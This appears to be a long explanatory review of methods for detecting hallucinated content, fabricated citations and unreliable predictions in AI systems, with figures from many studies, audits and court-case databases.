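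### Scores inflated by crude answer matching

Some published results for detectors were too high because researchers graded the models' answers badly. Many studies grade an answer by what proportion of its words match a reference answer. If the reference is one word, a correct but wordy answer scores low, and these studies mark it wrong. A detector that only responds to length then appears to detect errors.

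*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to regrade answers from two small models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human graders much better than word matching did. On one dataset, regrading lowered the AUROC of a word-probability score from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. The average AUROC of semantic entropy changed less, from 0.78 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.75 to 0.76 for the other. Answer length alone often detected errors about as well as the more complicated methods.

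### What each method costs

| Detector | Extra work for each answer | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A short extra reply | Text only |
| Semantic entropy, counting version | About ten more answers, plus comparisons | Text only |
| Probe | Almost none, after training | Internal activity |

Farquhar and colleagues compare each new answer with one member of every existing group. Ten answers with ten different meanings therefore need 45 comparisons, each in both directions. The two-answer check in the open-rubric experiment by Kalai and colleagues is similar but takes much less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict the semantic entropy from the model's internal activity, which avoids the need for repeated answers.

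Asking a model how confident it is takes little compute and works with any chatbot. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests stated confidence in 15 frontier models, partly because companies often withhold the token probabilities and internal activity that other methods need. However, *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes stated confidence as severely miscalibrated.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes

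A probe can score every token as the model produces it, so software can flag an invented name, date or citation before the answer is finished. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built such probes for five open-weight models in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They prompted the models for long, detailed answers, then had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and mark which names and other details had support. The simple probe learned to predict these marks from a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. Another version also trained small changes to the model itself.

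Each name gets the highest score of any token in it, because the error may be in just one part. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (not in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
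| Mathematical solutions (not in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

When its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of the genuine details in long answers, the adapted probe catches about 70% of the invented ones. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 names, 5% of them invented. The probe would flag 35 of the 50 invented names and 95 of the 950 genuine ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct.

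Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to replace risky answers with "I don't know". Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also removed about half of the correct answers, and they do not consider the method ready for production. The probe is also limited by errors in its labels, which came from Claude. In a test set with planted mistakes, Claude found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probe may also miss false links between real things, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited a famous paper to Andrej Karpathy.

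### Probes on unfamiliar material

The probes of Obeso and colleagues kept their accuracy on medical answers they had not been trained on, but many other probes do worse on new material. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested probes that detect whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document. Probes trained on one collection and tested on another had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The training collection contained no dialogue, which may explain the weaker result there. It did contain summaries, but the AUROC on summaries was still 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on the original collection. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) likewise found that neither its new probe nor a standard one transferred reliably between three sets of questions.

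One explanation is that probes learn something different from each dataset. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compared the directions in a model's internal activity that separate right from wrong answers. Directions from different datasets had a similarity of at most 0.15, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When the researchers split a single dataset by topic, the directions in the two halves were largely the same. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) similarly found that, in five models, the neurons that predicted errors differed between six subject areas.

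Varied training data may matter more than a sophisticated probe. In tests by Obeso and colleagues, probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones.

### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

These detectors are weakest on errors that a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models each question again 15 times and separated the errors that were repeated every time from those that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions.

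| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on two models, same dataset | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

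Semantic entropy can do worse than chance at detecting errors that a model repeats across samples. The entropy of these errors is almost zero, while some correct answers vary a little and so look more suspicious. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If this trend continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

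*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) asked four models each question three times and found that 16% to 77% of errors had a dominant repeated answer. For example, one model answered all three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, although he plays football. A detector based on agreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on other errors.

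Part of that gap exists by definition, because the researchers sorted the errors by agreement and then tested a detector that measures agreement. When they instead measured how much the wording or meaning of the full responses varied, the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29. Whether an error repeats depends on more than the question. Of 347 questions that the models LLaDA and Dream both got wrong, 181 produced a repeated error in LLaDA and varying errors in Dream.

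Post-training may make confident errors more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their chat versions on about 22,000 questions. Confident errors, defined as wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%, rose from 97 to 1,366 in Mistral-7B and by a factor of 10 to 35 across the five models. About 68% of the chat models' confident errors appeared again when the researchers sampled more answers.

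The paper's counts are not fully consistent. It reports 1,768 confident errors for the chat version of Qwen3-8B in one comparison and 924 in another. It also reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in chat models. Farquhar and colleagues measured 0.79 in chat models, so the 0.51 figure may apply mainly to the confident errors that Huang and colleagues resampled.

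Models can make confident errors even when they have the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations on questions where the model had this knowledge, and found high certainty in 9% to 43% of the hallucinations, depending on the model, prompt and measure of certainty.

Chauhan sorts errors by whether the wrong answer changes and how probable its words are, which shows what each method can detect:

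| | High word probabilities | Low word probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer changes | Repeated answers | Repeated answers or word probabilities |
| The wrong answer stays the same | Neither | Word probabilities |

A second model may detect an error that the first model's repeated answers and internal signals do not reveal, provided it does not share the mistake. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. This is why Tan and colleagues got better results by adding a probe on a second model that processed the first model's answer.

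A second model does not help when no model can know the answer. All three kinds of detector in Chauhan's study had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.59 on questions with no known answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) concludes that the most direct way to detect errors that come from false knowledge is to compare answers with external evidence.

### Uncertainty, familiarity and falsehood

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary. It is useful for judging whether an answer has any basis, because it can flag a lucky guess as well as a wrong one. It is less useful for finding false statements. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes.

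A detector that uses a model's internal directions for known and unknown names measures how familiar a name is, so it could flag an invented footballer but miss a false claim about a famous one.

Probes trained on right and wrong answers come closest to measuring falsehood, although they may learn some other feature that accompanies errors in their training data. Scores computed from internal activity without such training can be even less specific to falsehood. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested several of these scores. Two detected irrelevant answers with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96, but the best AUROC for factual errors about history was only 0.75, even on the most severe errors.

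### Long answers

Comparing whole answers reveals little about which claims are wrong, because a long answer contains many claims and two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) split each answer into about 25 claims, had the model write ten more answers to the same prompt, and measured how many of those answers supported each claim. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and Llama 4 Maverick.

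This detector and a more complex variant did best, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on science and geography. An approach based on the long-answer version of semantic entropy did worse, at 0.56 to 0.65. It turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and compares the answers. Stated confidence scored between that approach and the best two detectors.

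Turning claims into questions often fails because the question has several right answers. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes a question about her profession, and the model can correctly answer comedian, writer or presenter. The method counts this variety as uncertainty. It also takes a lot of computation, since generating six answers for each of 25 claims adds 150 answers, though short ones.

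Removing uncertain claims can make a text more accurate even when the uncertainty score has only a moderate AUROC. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, this would remove about 23 false ones, but also about 27 true ones.

These are among the best results from 2026 on widely used commercial models, and they show that accuracy on short answers does not carry over reliably to long ones. All the models in the study are older than Gemini 4 and GPT-6. If newer models make fewer errors but repeat more of them, the same detectors could do worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the grading using Wikipedia articles, and it may have made mistakes.

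### What a detector can learn from true statements

A detector could instead study a large collection of true statements and flag whatever does not fit. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that this is usually impossible without further assumptions. In their version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, the opponent again reveals valid statements one at a time, and the detector must eventually settle on whether the language model can produce anything invalid.

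Suppose, for example, that the model can produce any whole number, and that either all whole numbers are valid or only those up to some unknown limit. The opponent shows the number 1 again and again. If the limit is 1, the model hallucinates, so a working detector must eventually report a hallucination. The opponent then shows 2 until the detector reports a hallucination again, then 3, and so on forever. Every whole number is eventually shown to be valid, so the model never hallucinates, yet the detector reports a hallucination infinitely often.

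Labelled errors remove this obstacle. Suppose every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, and the detector flags the model only when it finds a statement labelled false that the model can produce. The detector will then eventually flag any model that can produce a false statement, and will never flag one that can't.

The proof sets no limit on how long this takes, and it concerns whether a model ever hallucinates rather than whether a particular answer is false. It therefore gives no error rate for a real detector. It is still a reason to train probes on known errors as well as correct answers, but someone has to identify those errors first. Obeso and colleagues' probes need no outside source while they run, although their training labels came from web searches.

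## Detecting fabrication by checking claims and citations against sources

Checking an answer against outside sources can expose a false statement even if the model repeats it consistently and confidently. The difficult parts are finding the right evidence and deciding what to conclude when there is none.

### Checking a paragraph claim by claim

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won two Nobel Prizes, both in chemistry, and kept a cat." A checker, which can be a person or another language model with a search tool, first splits the passage into single claims and replaces "she" with Curie's name so that each claim makes sense alone. The checker then looks for evidence on each claim and gives a verdict.

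| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Curie was born in 1867 | Biographies agree | Supported |
| Curie won two Nobel Prizes | She won in 1903 and 1911 | Supported |
| Both prizes were in chemistry | The 1903 prize was in physics | Contradicted |
| Curie kept a cat called Polonium | The search returns nothing | Not found |

The last step combines the verdicts into a score. Three of the five claims are supported, so the paragraph scores 60%. The score depends on how the checker splits the text into claims. If it kept the birthplace and year in one claim, two of four claims would be supported, and the score would be 50%.

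Carelessly splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide an error. "Curie won her first Nobel Prize after her husband died in 1906" might become "Curie won a Nobel Prize" and "Curie's husband died in 1906". Both are true, but the original sentence is false because she won her first prize in 1903.

Two systems made this procedure standard. FActScore (Sewon Min and colleagues, 2023) checked biographies against Wikipedia, and SAFE (Google DeepMind researchers, 2024) had a language model run Google searches for each claim. Newer checkers, such as the automatic judge that Fan and colleagues used, can also read whole documents.

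### Why "not found" does not mean false

A failed search is strong evidence against a claim only if the search would probably have succeeded had the claim been true. Suppose a checker considers two claims equally likely to be true or false, one about a Nobel Prize and one about a pet. Its search finds support for 98% of true claims about prizes but only 20% of true claims about pets, and never for a false claim. After a failed search, the chance that the claim is true is

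0.02 / (0.02 + 1) ≈ 2% for the prize

0.80 / (0.80 + 1) ≈ 44% for the pet

The cat might therefore be real, and a checker that reports it as false makes an error. FActScore's reliance on Wikipedia made this more likely, since a true detail from a printed biography counts as unsupported if Wikipedia omits it. A reader who wants only well-founded statements can still reasonably remove everything the checker could not find, but someone estimating how often a model is wrong needs to count "not found" and "contradicted" separately.

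### How accurate model judges are

SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When its developers examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76. Agreement with human annotators can understate a judge's accuracy because the annotators also make mistakes.

More recent judges still make mistakes. People agreed with 88% of the content verdicts that Fan and colleagues checked and 78% of the fabrication verdicts that Naboulsi checked, but both samples were small.

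These errors can badly distort an estimate of how often a model is wrong. Take the figures for Claude Sonnet 4, which caught 81% of planted mistakes for Obeso and colleagues and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. If 5% of a text's claims were false, a judge with these rates would flag

0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.16 ≈ 19%

A researcher who knows both rates can work backwards:

true error rate = (share flagged − 0.16) / (0.81 − 0.16)

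This recovers the 5% only if the judge performs as it did on the sample used to measure its accuracy. The correction also doesn't identify which flagged claims are false. If the judge's mistakes were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 99% of completely true texts with 25 claims.

A model judge may also rate its own output too highly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. Most of the effects had faded, but model judges' preference for their own text had grown stronger. A judge from a different model family is therefore safer.

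### Checking whether a citation exists

Citations are easier to check than most claims, because databases list most scholarly articles and a cited work either exists or doesn't. A checker looks up the title and compares the citation's authors, journal, year and identifier, such as a DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to an article), with the database record.

Citations that partly match a real work are hard to classify. Nature (2026) describes a citation to a supposed *Nature* article by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. Its title resembled that of a 2021 preprint (a paper posted online without peer review) that Cabanac had never formally published, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A lenient checker might accept this citation as a real work with wrong details, while a strict one would also reject many honest citations with typing mistakes.

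A missing record does not prove that a work is invented. *GhostCite* (2026), which introduces an open-source checker called CiteVerifier, points out that citation formats vary and that the databases are incomplete and inconsistent. Similarly, a web link that no longer works may once have led to a real page. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) uses the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to separate dead links from addresses that never existed.

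### An audit of 97 million biomedical references

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, *The Lancet*, 2026) audited 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. The papers dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 and contained 125.6 million references. The researchers checked the 97.1 million references (77%) that carried an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The rest were mostly websites, books and reports that PubMed does not index.

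1. Software looked up each identifier and compared the title on record with the title in the reference.
2. Where the two differed, further software removed cases caused by errors in reading the file.
3. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed probable formatting problems, such as a shortened version of a real title.
4. The researchers searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. They classed a title as fabricated if none of the four had it, and as a reference error if the work existed under another identifier.

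The system flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts and found that 91% of the flagged references among them were fabricated. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 4,046 are fabricated. The check did not measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

Fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to Practical Neurology, the audit could not determine the cause, and fraudulent "paper mills" or deliberate misconduct could also produce such references.

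Topaz also led an audit of 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science. According to Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), the audit found 1,135 suspect references among 21.6 million with a DOI, and two experts confirmed 85.8% of a random sample of 400. The rate of affected papers rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in early 2026. Most affected papers had one or two suspect references, but 27 papers with at least five accounted for more than a third of all suspect references.

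### Why another audit estimated 146,932 in one year

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They estimate that the archives they studied gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

| | Topaz and colleagues (*The Lancet*) | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | PubMed Central | PubMed Central and three preprint archives: arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN |
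| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | January 2020 to August 2025 |
| References checked | Only those with a PubMed identifier | Academic references with a title |
| What counts as invented | A title missing from four databases, after filtering | The rise in unmatched titles since late 2022 |
| Result | 4,046 over the whole period | 146,932 in 2025, partly projected |

Zhao and colleagues estimated the share of references that were fabricated, without deciding which individual ones were fake. Even before chatbots were common, their software failed to match some real works because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. The share of unmatched references stayed fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated it as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.39% in arXiv and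 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. They projected the trend to the end of the year.

The wider choice of archives explains only part of the difference in totals. PubMed Central alone accounts for 64% of the August estimate, which appears to be scaled up from a 10% sample of its papers. The excess there was 27 in 10,000 references. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers and checked about 39 references per paper, which works out to 1.3 in 10,000 references. The two rates differ by a factor of about 20, although they cover much the same archive.

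The main reason is probably that the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. An article that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch a fake reference only if it carried another article's identifier or a made-up one. Most fakes may be among the 23% of references that the audit left out. If all the fakes that Zhao and colleagues estimate were in that group, they would make up about 1.2% of it, which is plausible.

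Anything that makes real references harder to match would also raise the estimate of 146,932. For example, if authors began to cite more reports that the databases don't cover, and this added 0.1 percentage points to the unmatched share, it would account for more than a third of the 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues present their figure as a probable lower bound, partly because their matching tolerates misspelt titles. They also found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI use, which supports their explanation for the rise.

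The *Lancet* figure is a count of specific cases, most of which reviewers would confirm, but it misses an unknown number of other fabricated references in science. The larger figure is less certain but a better guide to the scale of the problem.

### False alarms among millions of genuine references

Even a checker that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of genuine references would raise about 97,000 false alarms among 97.1 million references. If it also caught all 4,046 fabricated references in the *Lancet* audit, only 4% of its flags would be correct.

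To reach 91% precision with 4,046 flags, the system could wrongly flag only about 364 references, or fewer than four per million genuine ones. It therefore needed many filters, each of which may also have removed some real fabrications.

*GhostCite* used software to check 2.2 million citations in papers from leading computer science conferences and flagged 2,530, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 에이전트가 학술 논문 망친다…'유령 인용' 81% 늘어*. Sixteen people spent about a month checking the flagged citations by hand and confirmed only 739 (29%) as invalid.

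Some of those errors were not caused by AI. From 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of the papers each year had an invalid citation, and the share rose to 1.61% in 2025. Sixteen papers cited a real paper, "AugMix", under the same wrong title, probably because researchers copied it from one another's reference lists.

A journal editor can use a much less precise checker than someone auditing a whole archive. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reference, about 5% of honest manuscripts with 50 references would be flagged, and the editor or author could look up the flagged work in a few minutes. Automatically rejecting flagged manuscripts would be unfair, since most flags would be wrong if fabricated references were as rare as in the *Lancet* audit.

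### Whether new models still invent references

In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and reported in November 2026 that these rarely invented citations, although some models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, notes that the strongest models invent citations at a rate at or near zero.

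Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as "expired", meaning at most a fifth of the original effect remains in their fitted trend. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the problem may remain despite the label. They class two related findings, on invented software packages and hallucinations about niche subjects, as weakened.

*Nature* also reported on the retest. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, Topaz responded that fabricated references in papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. Both findings can be true, because they measure different things:

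invented references in print = references taken from models × share invented × share that authors fail to remove

If the share of AI-generated references that are invented fell from 50% to 5%, but researchers took 20 times as many references from models, the number of invented references in print would double.

The audits also stop too early to show the effect of the newest models. The latest covers papers up to March 2026, many written months before publication. *GhostCite* had 13 models generate 375,440 citations and found that the share invented ranged from 14% to 95%, with 22% for Claude 4 and 51% for GPT-5. Researchers whose papers were audited could have used models of that generation. If researchers switch to newer models, the rate of invented citations should fall in papers published from late 2026 onwards.

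Fabrication rates also depend on the task. The models tested in *GhostCite* invented almost 99% of the citations they dated to 2025, so a literature review on an established subject is an easier test than a request for the latest work. Demanding citations can also increase fabrication, as Naboulsi's experiment showed. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) similarly found that stricter citation requirements went with more invalid references in 36 documents from four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. The retest is good evidence that the newest models have improved greatly, but it doesn't give an error rate for every request.

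### Court filings with invented cases

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the best-known count of invented citations in court. The database covers decisions from around the world in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually a citation to a case that doesn't exist. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

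| Date | Decisions listed | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| April 2026 | more than 1,300 | heise online |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that about 90% of the database's first 712 decisions date from 2025. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* attributes about 800 of the April total to the United States, and Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, puts the US count at 1,492 in October. The database grew by about five decisions a day between late December and October.

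These figures are a minimum for fake citations in court, because they include a filing only if someone noticed the problem and the court wrote about it. The growth could come partly from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. It also can't show whether current models are getting worse, since a court may rule months after a lawyer drafted the filing.

### How often people notice

Most fake references in preprints remain after moderation and journal publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations in papers submitted to arXiv pass moderation, although arXiv's moderators do not systematically check reference lists. The researchers also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to journal publication, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

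Fake references get through peer review partly because many reviewers don't check references thoroughly. *GhostCite* surveyed 30 reviewers, of whom 23 said they did not check thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake reference. Spot checks are also unlikely to catch a fake when a paper contains very few. If one of a paper's 50 references is fake, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 10% chance of finding it.

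Authors don't check references dependably either. In the survey, 86.7% of those who used AI said they always verified its output, yet 41.5% of respondents copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. Fabricated references can also look convincing. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references have published, on average, 68.8% more papers than researchers named in comparable genuine references.

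Undetected fake citations make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a fake work can get an entry. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as valid if several papers had cited it consistently, so a widely copied fake would pass their test.

Topaz and colleagues recommend automatically checking every reference before peer review, rather than only a handful. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that arXiv threatens a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, including hallucinated sources.

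### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation to a real source can still be wrong. Lexis+ AI, for example, attributed a genuine court order to a fictional judge. Zhao and colleagues believe that real works cited for claims they do not make are more common than invented works, and harder to detect.

As search tools improve, false accounts of real sources are likely to make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, concludes that specialised academic search systems such as Elicit and Consensus almost never invent a reference. But Fan and colleagues found that web search does much less to prevent false accounts of real sources than to prevent invented references. Davis and Mahmoud found that when they did not insist on citations, the models made unsupported claims more often than they invented references.

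Finding these errors requires repeating the claim-by-claim procedure with the cited work as the evidence. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes a method that tests whether each reference in a medical answer supports the statement it accompanies. The checker needs the full text, because an abstract often leaves out the detail in question. A checker that can read only the abstract should often report "not found".

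## Detecting unreliable predictions in systems already in use

A hospital's risk score predicts something that hasn't happened yet, so it can't be checked right away as a citation can. When the score appears, software can check only how closely the case resembles the training cases and how high the model's confidence is. The hospital can compare scores with outcomes later, but doctors may have changed those outcomes by acting on the scores.

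### Inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input is unlike the training data. Most methods either measure how far the model's internal representation of the input is from its representations of the training examples, or treat an uncertain prediction as a sign that the input is unusual.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither approach tests whether a case is unfamiliar. A model trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may confidently label a dog as a truck. In one test, they trained an image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance check distinguished the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to tell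 dogs from cats. A model may also be uncertain about a familiar case because it is ambiguous, so an uncertainty check can wrongly flag it as unfamiliar.

Even a perfect check for unfamiliar inputs would miss many errors. *TrustLoRA* (2025) points out that such a check accepts every case of a known type, including those the model gets wrong. If a patient with early sepsis has the same recorded values as thousands of healthy patients in the training data, the case looks familiar and the model gives it a low risk. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs did worse at detecting ordinary errors.

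*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) tested six checks on a model already in use for outlining the liver in CT scans. Three readers judged 13 of 400 outlines to be failures. The three checks based on the model's output probabilities caught seven, four and two of them. The best check compared outlines from five versions of the model, each trained on a different selection of scans, and flagged a scan when the outlines' edges disagreed. It caught all 13 failures but also flagged about 46 good outlines, so roughly one flag in five was correct.

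The same check caught all five failures among 100 scans from other hospitals. These are small numbers. The researchers also needed 52 known failures from an earlier set of scans to help choose the thresholds. The five versions learned from overlapping data, so they could all make the same mistake, much as a language model can repeat a false answer every time.

### Conformal prediction step by step

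Conformal prediction returns a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one at a chosen rate. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. If a hospital accepts an error rate (α) of 0.1, the set should contain the true outcome for 90% of patients.

1. The hospital sets aside n past cases that the model did not learn from. Here n is 99.
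2. Each case gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave a patient a 20% risk of sepsis and the patient developed it, the score is 0.8.
3. The software sorts the scores and finds the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounding up if necessary. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.75.
4. For a new patient, the software calculates the score that each possible outcome would have, and returns every outcome that scores no higher than the cut-off.

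With a cut-off of 0.75, the set contains every outcome with a probability of at least 25%. For a patient with a 10% risk of sepsis, the set contains only "no sepsis". For a patient with a 40% risk, it contains both outcomes, so the doctor knows the prediction is inconclusive.

The guarantee holds if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, because their score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The set contains the true outcome whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90% (ties can only raise it). With too few cases, the set has to include every outcome. For example, with 9 cases and an α of 0.05, the cutoff rank would be 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there is no tenth score.

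This argument also holds for a useless model, which would reach 90% by returning both outcomes for most patients. The 90% is an average over patients and over possible selections of the held-out cases. With any particular set of 99 held-out cases, the true figure could easily be three percentage points higher or lower.

The method can also fail for a subgroup even when its average is on target. Suppose the sets contain the true outcome for 846 of 900 patients in a large group (94%), but for only 54 of 100 in a small one (54%). The total is still 900 of 1,000, the promised 90%. This kind of failure is especially likely with rare outcomes. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, a system that returns "no sepsis" for everyone is right for 97% of patients but misses every case.

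One remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each outcome. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* does this for three courses of sepsis: rapid death, persistent illness and recovery. This controls the error rate within each outcome, but requires enough held-out cases of each. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual patient whatever the data look like.

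The guarantee also no longer holds under distribution shift, when new patients differ from the held-out ones. If a new laboratory analyser changes the inputs so that the true outcome scores above 0.75 for a quarter of patients, the sets contain the true outcome only 75% of the time, and nothing on the screen shows the drop. A variant of the method corrects for a changed mix of patients by giving more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new ones, but it assumes that patients with the same inputs still have the same risk.

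### Withholding a prediction

A system can withhold its prediction when the conformal set contains more than one outcome. The model in *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor*, which predicts death from sepsis, flags such patients for a clinician to review. A stricter rule leaves fewer errors among the predictions that doctors see, but also withholds more correct ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 100 are wrong, and withholds the least certain first (the numbers are invented):

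| Predictions withheld | Predictions shown | Errors among those shown | Correct predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0 |
| 200 | 800 | 50 (6%) | 150 |
| 500 | 500 | 20 (4%) | 420 |

The first 200 withheld predictions include 50 errors, but the next 300 include only 30. Doctors have to assess all the withheld cases without help, and these are often the hardest.

Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built a sepsis prediction model called COMPOSER that can decline to make a prediction. Before calculating a patient's risk, the model uses a conformal test to compare the patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data don't resemble either group closely enough, it returns "indeterminate". The researchers tested the model on emergency and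 intensive care patients in two American health systems.

COMPOSER withheld roughly 20% of its predictions for patients without sepsis and 8% for those with it. Only about 1% of patients with sepsis had every prediction withheld during the hours when a warning would have counted. In intensive care at the second hospital, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler network. For 20 patients, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six.

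These results probably overstate the benefit of withholding, because the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's method of handling missing data. The share of alarms that were correct barely changed, at 24.3% compared with 23.0%. An 85% drop in false alarms at the same sensitivity should have raised that share much more, unless the two measures count alarms differently.

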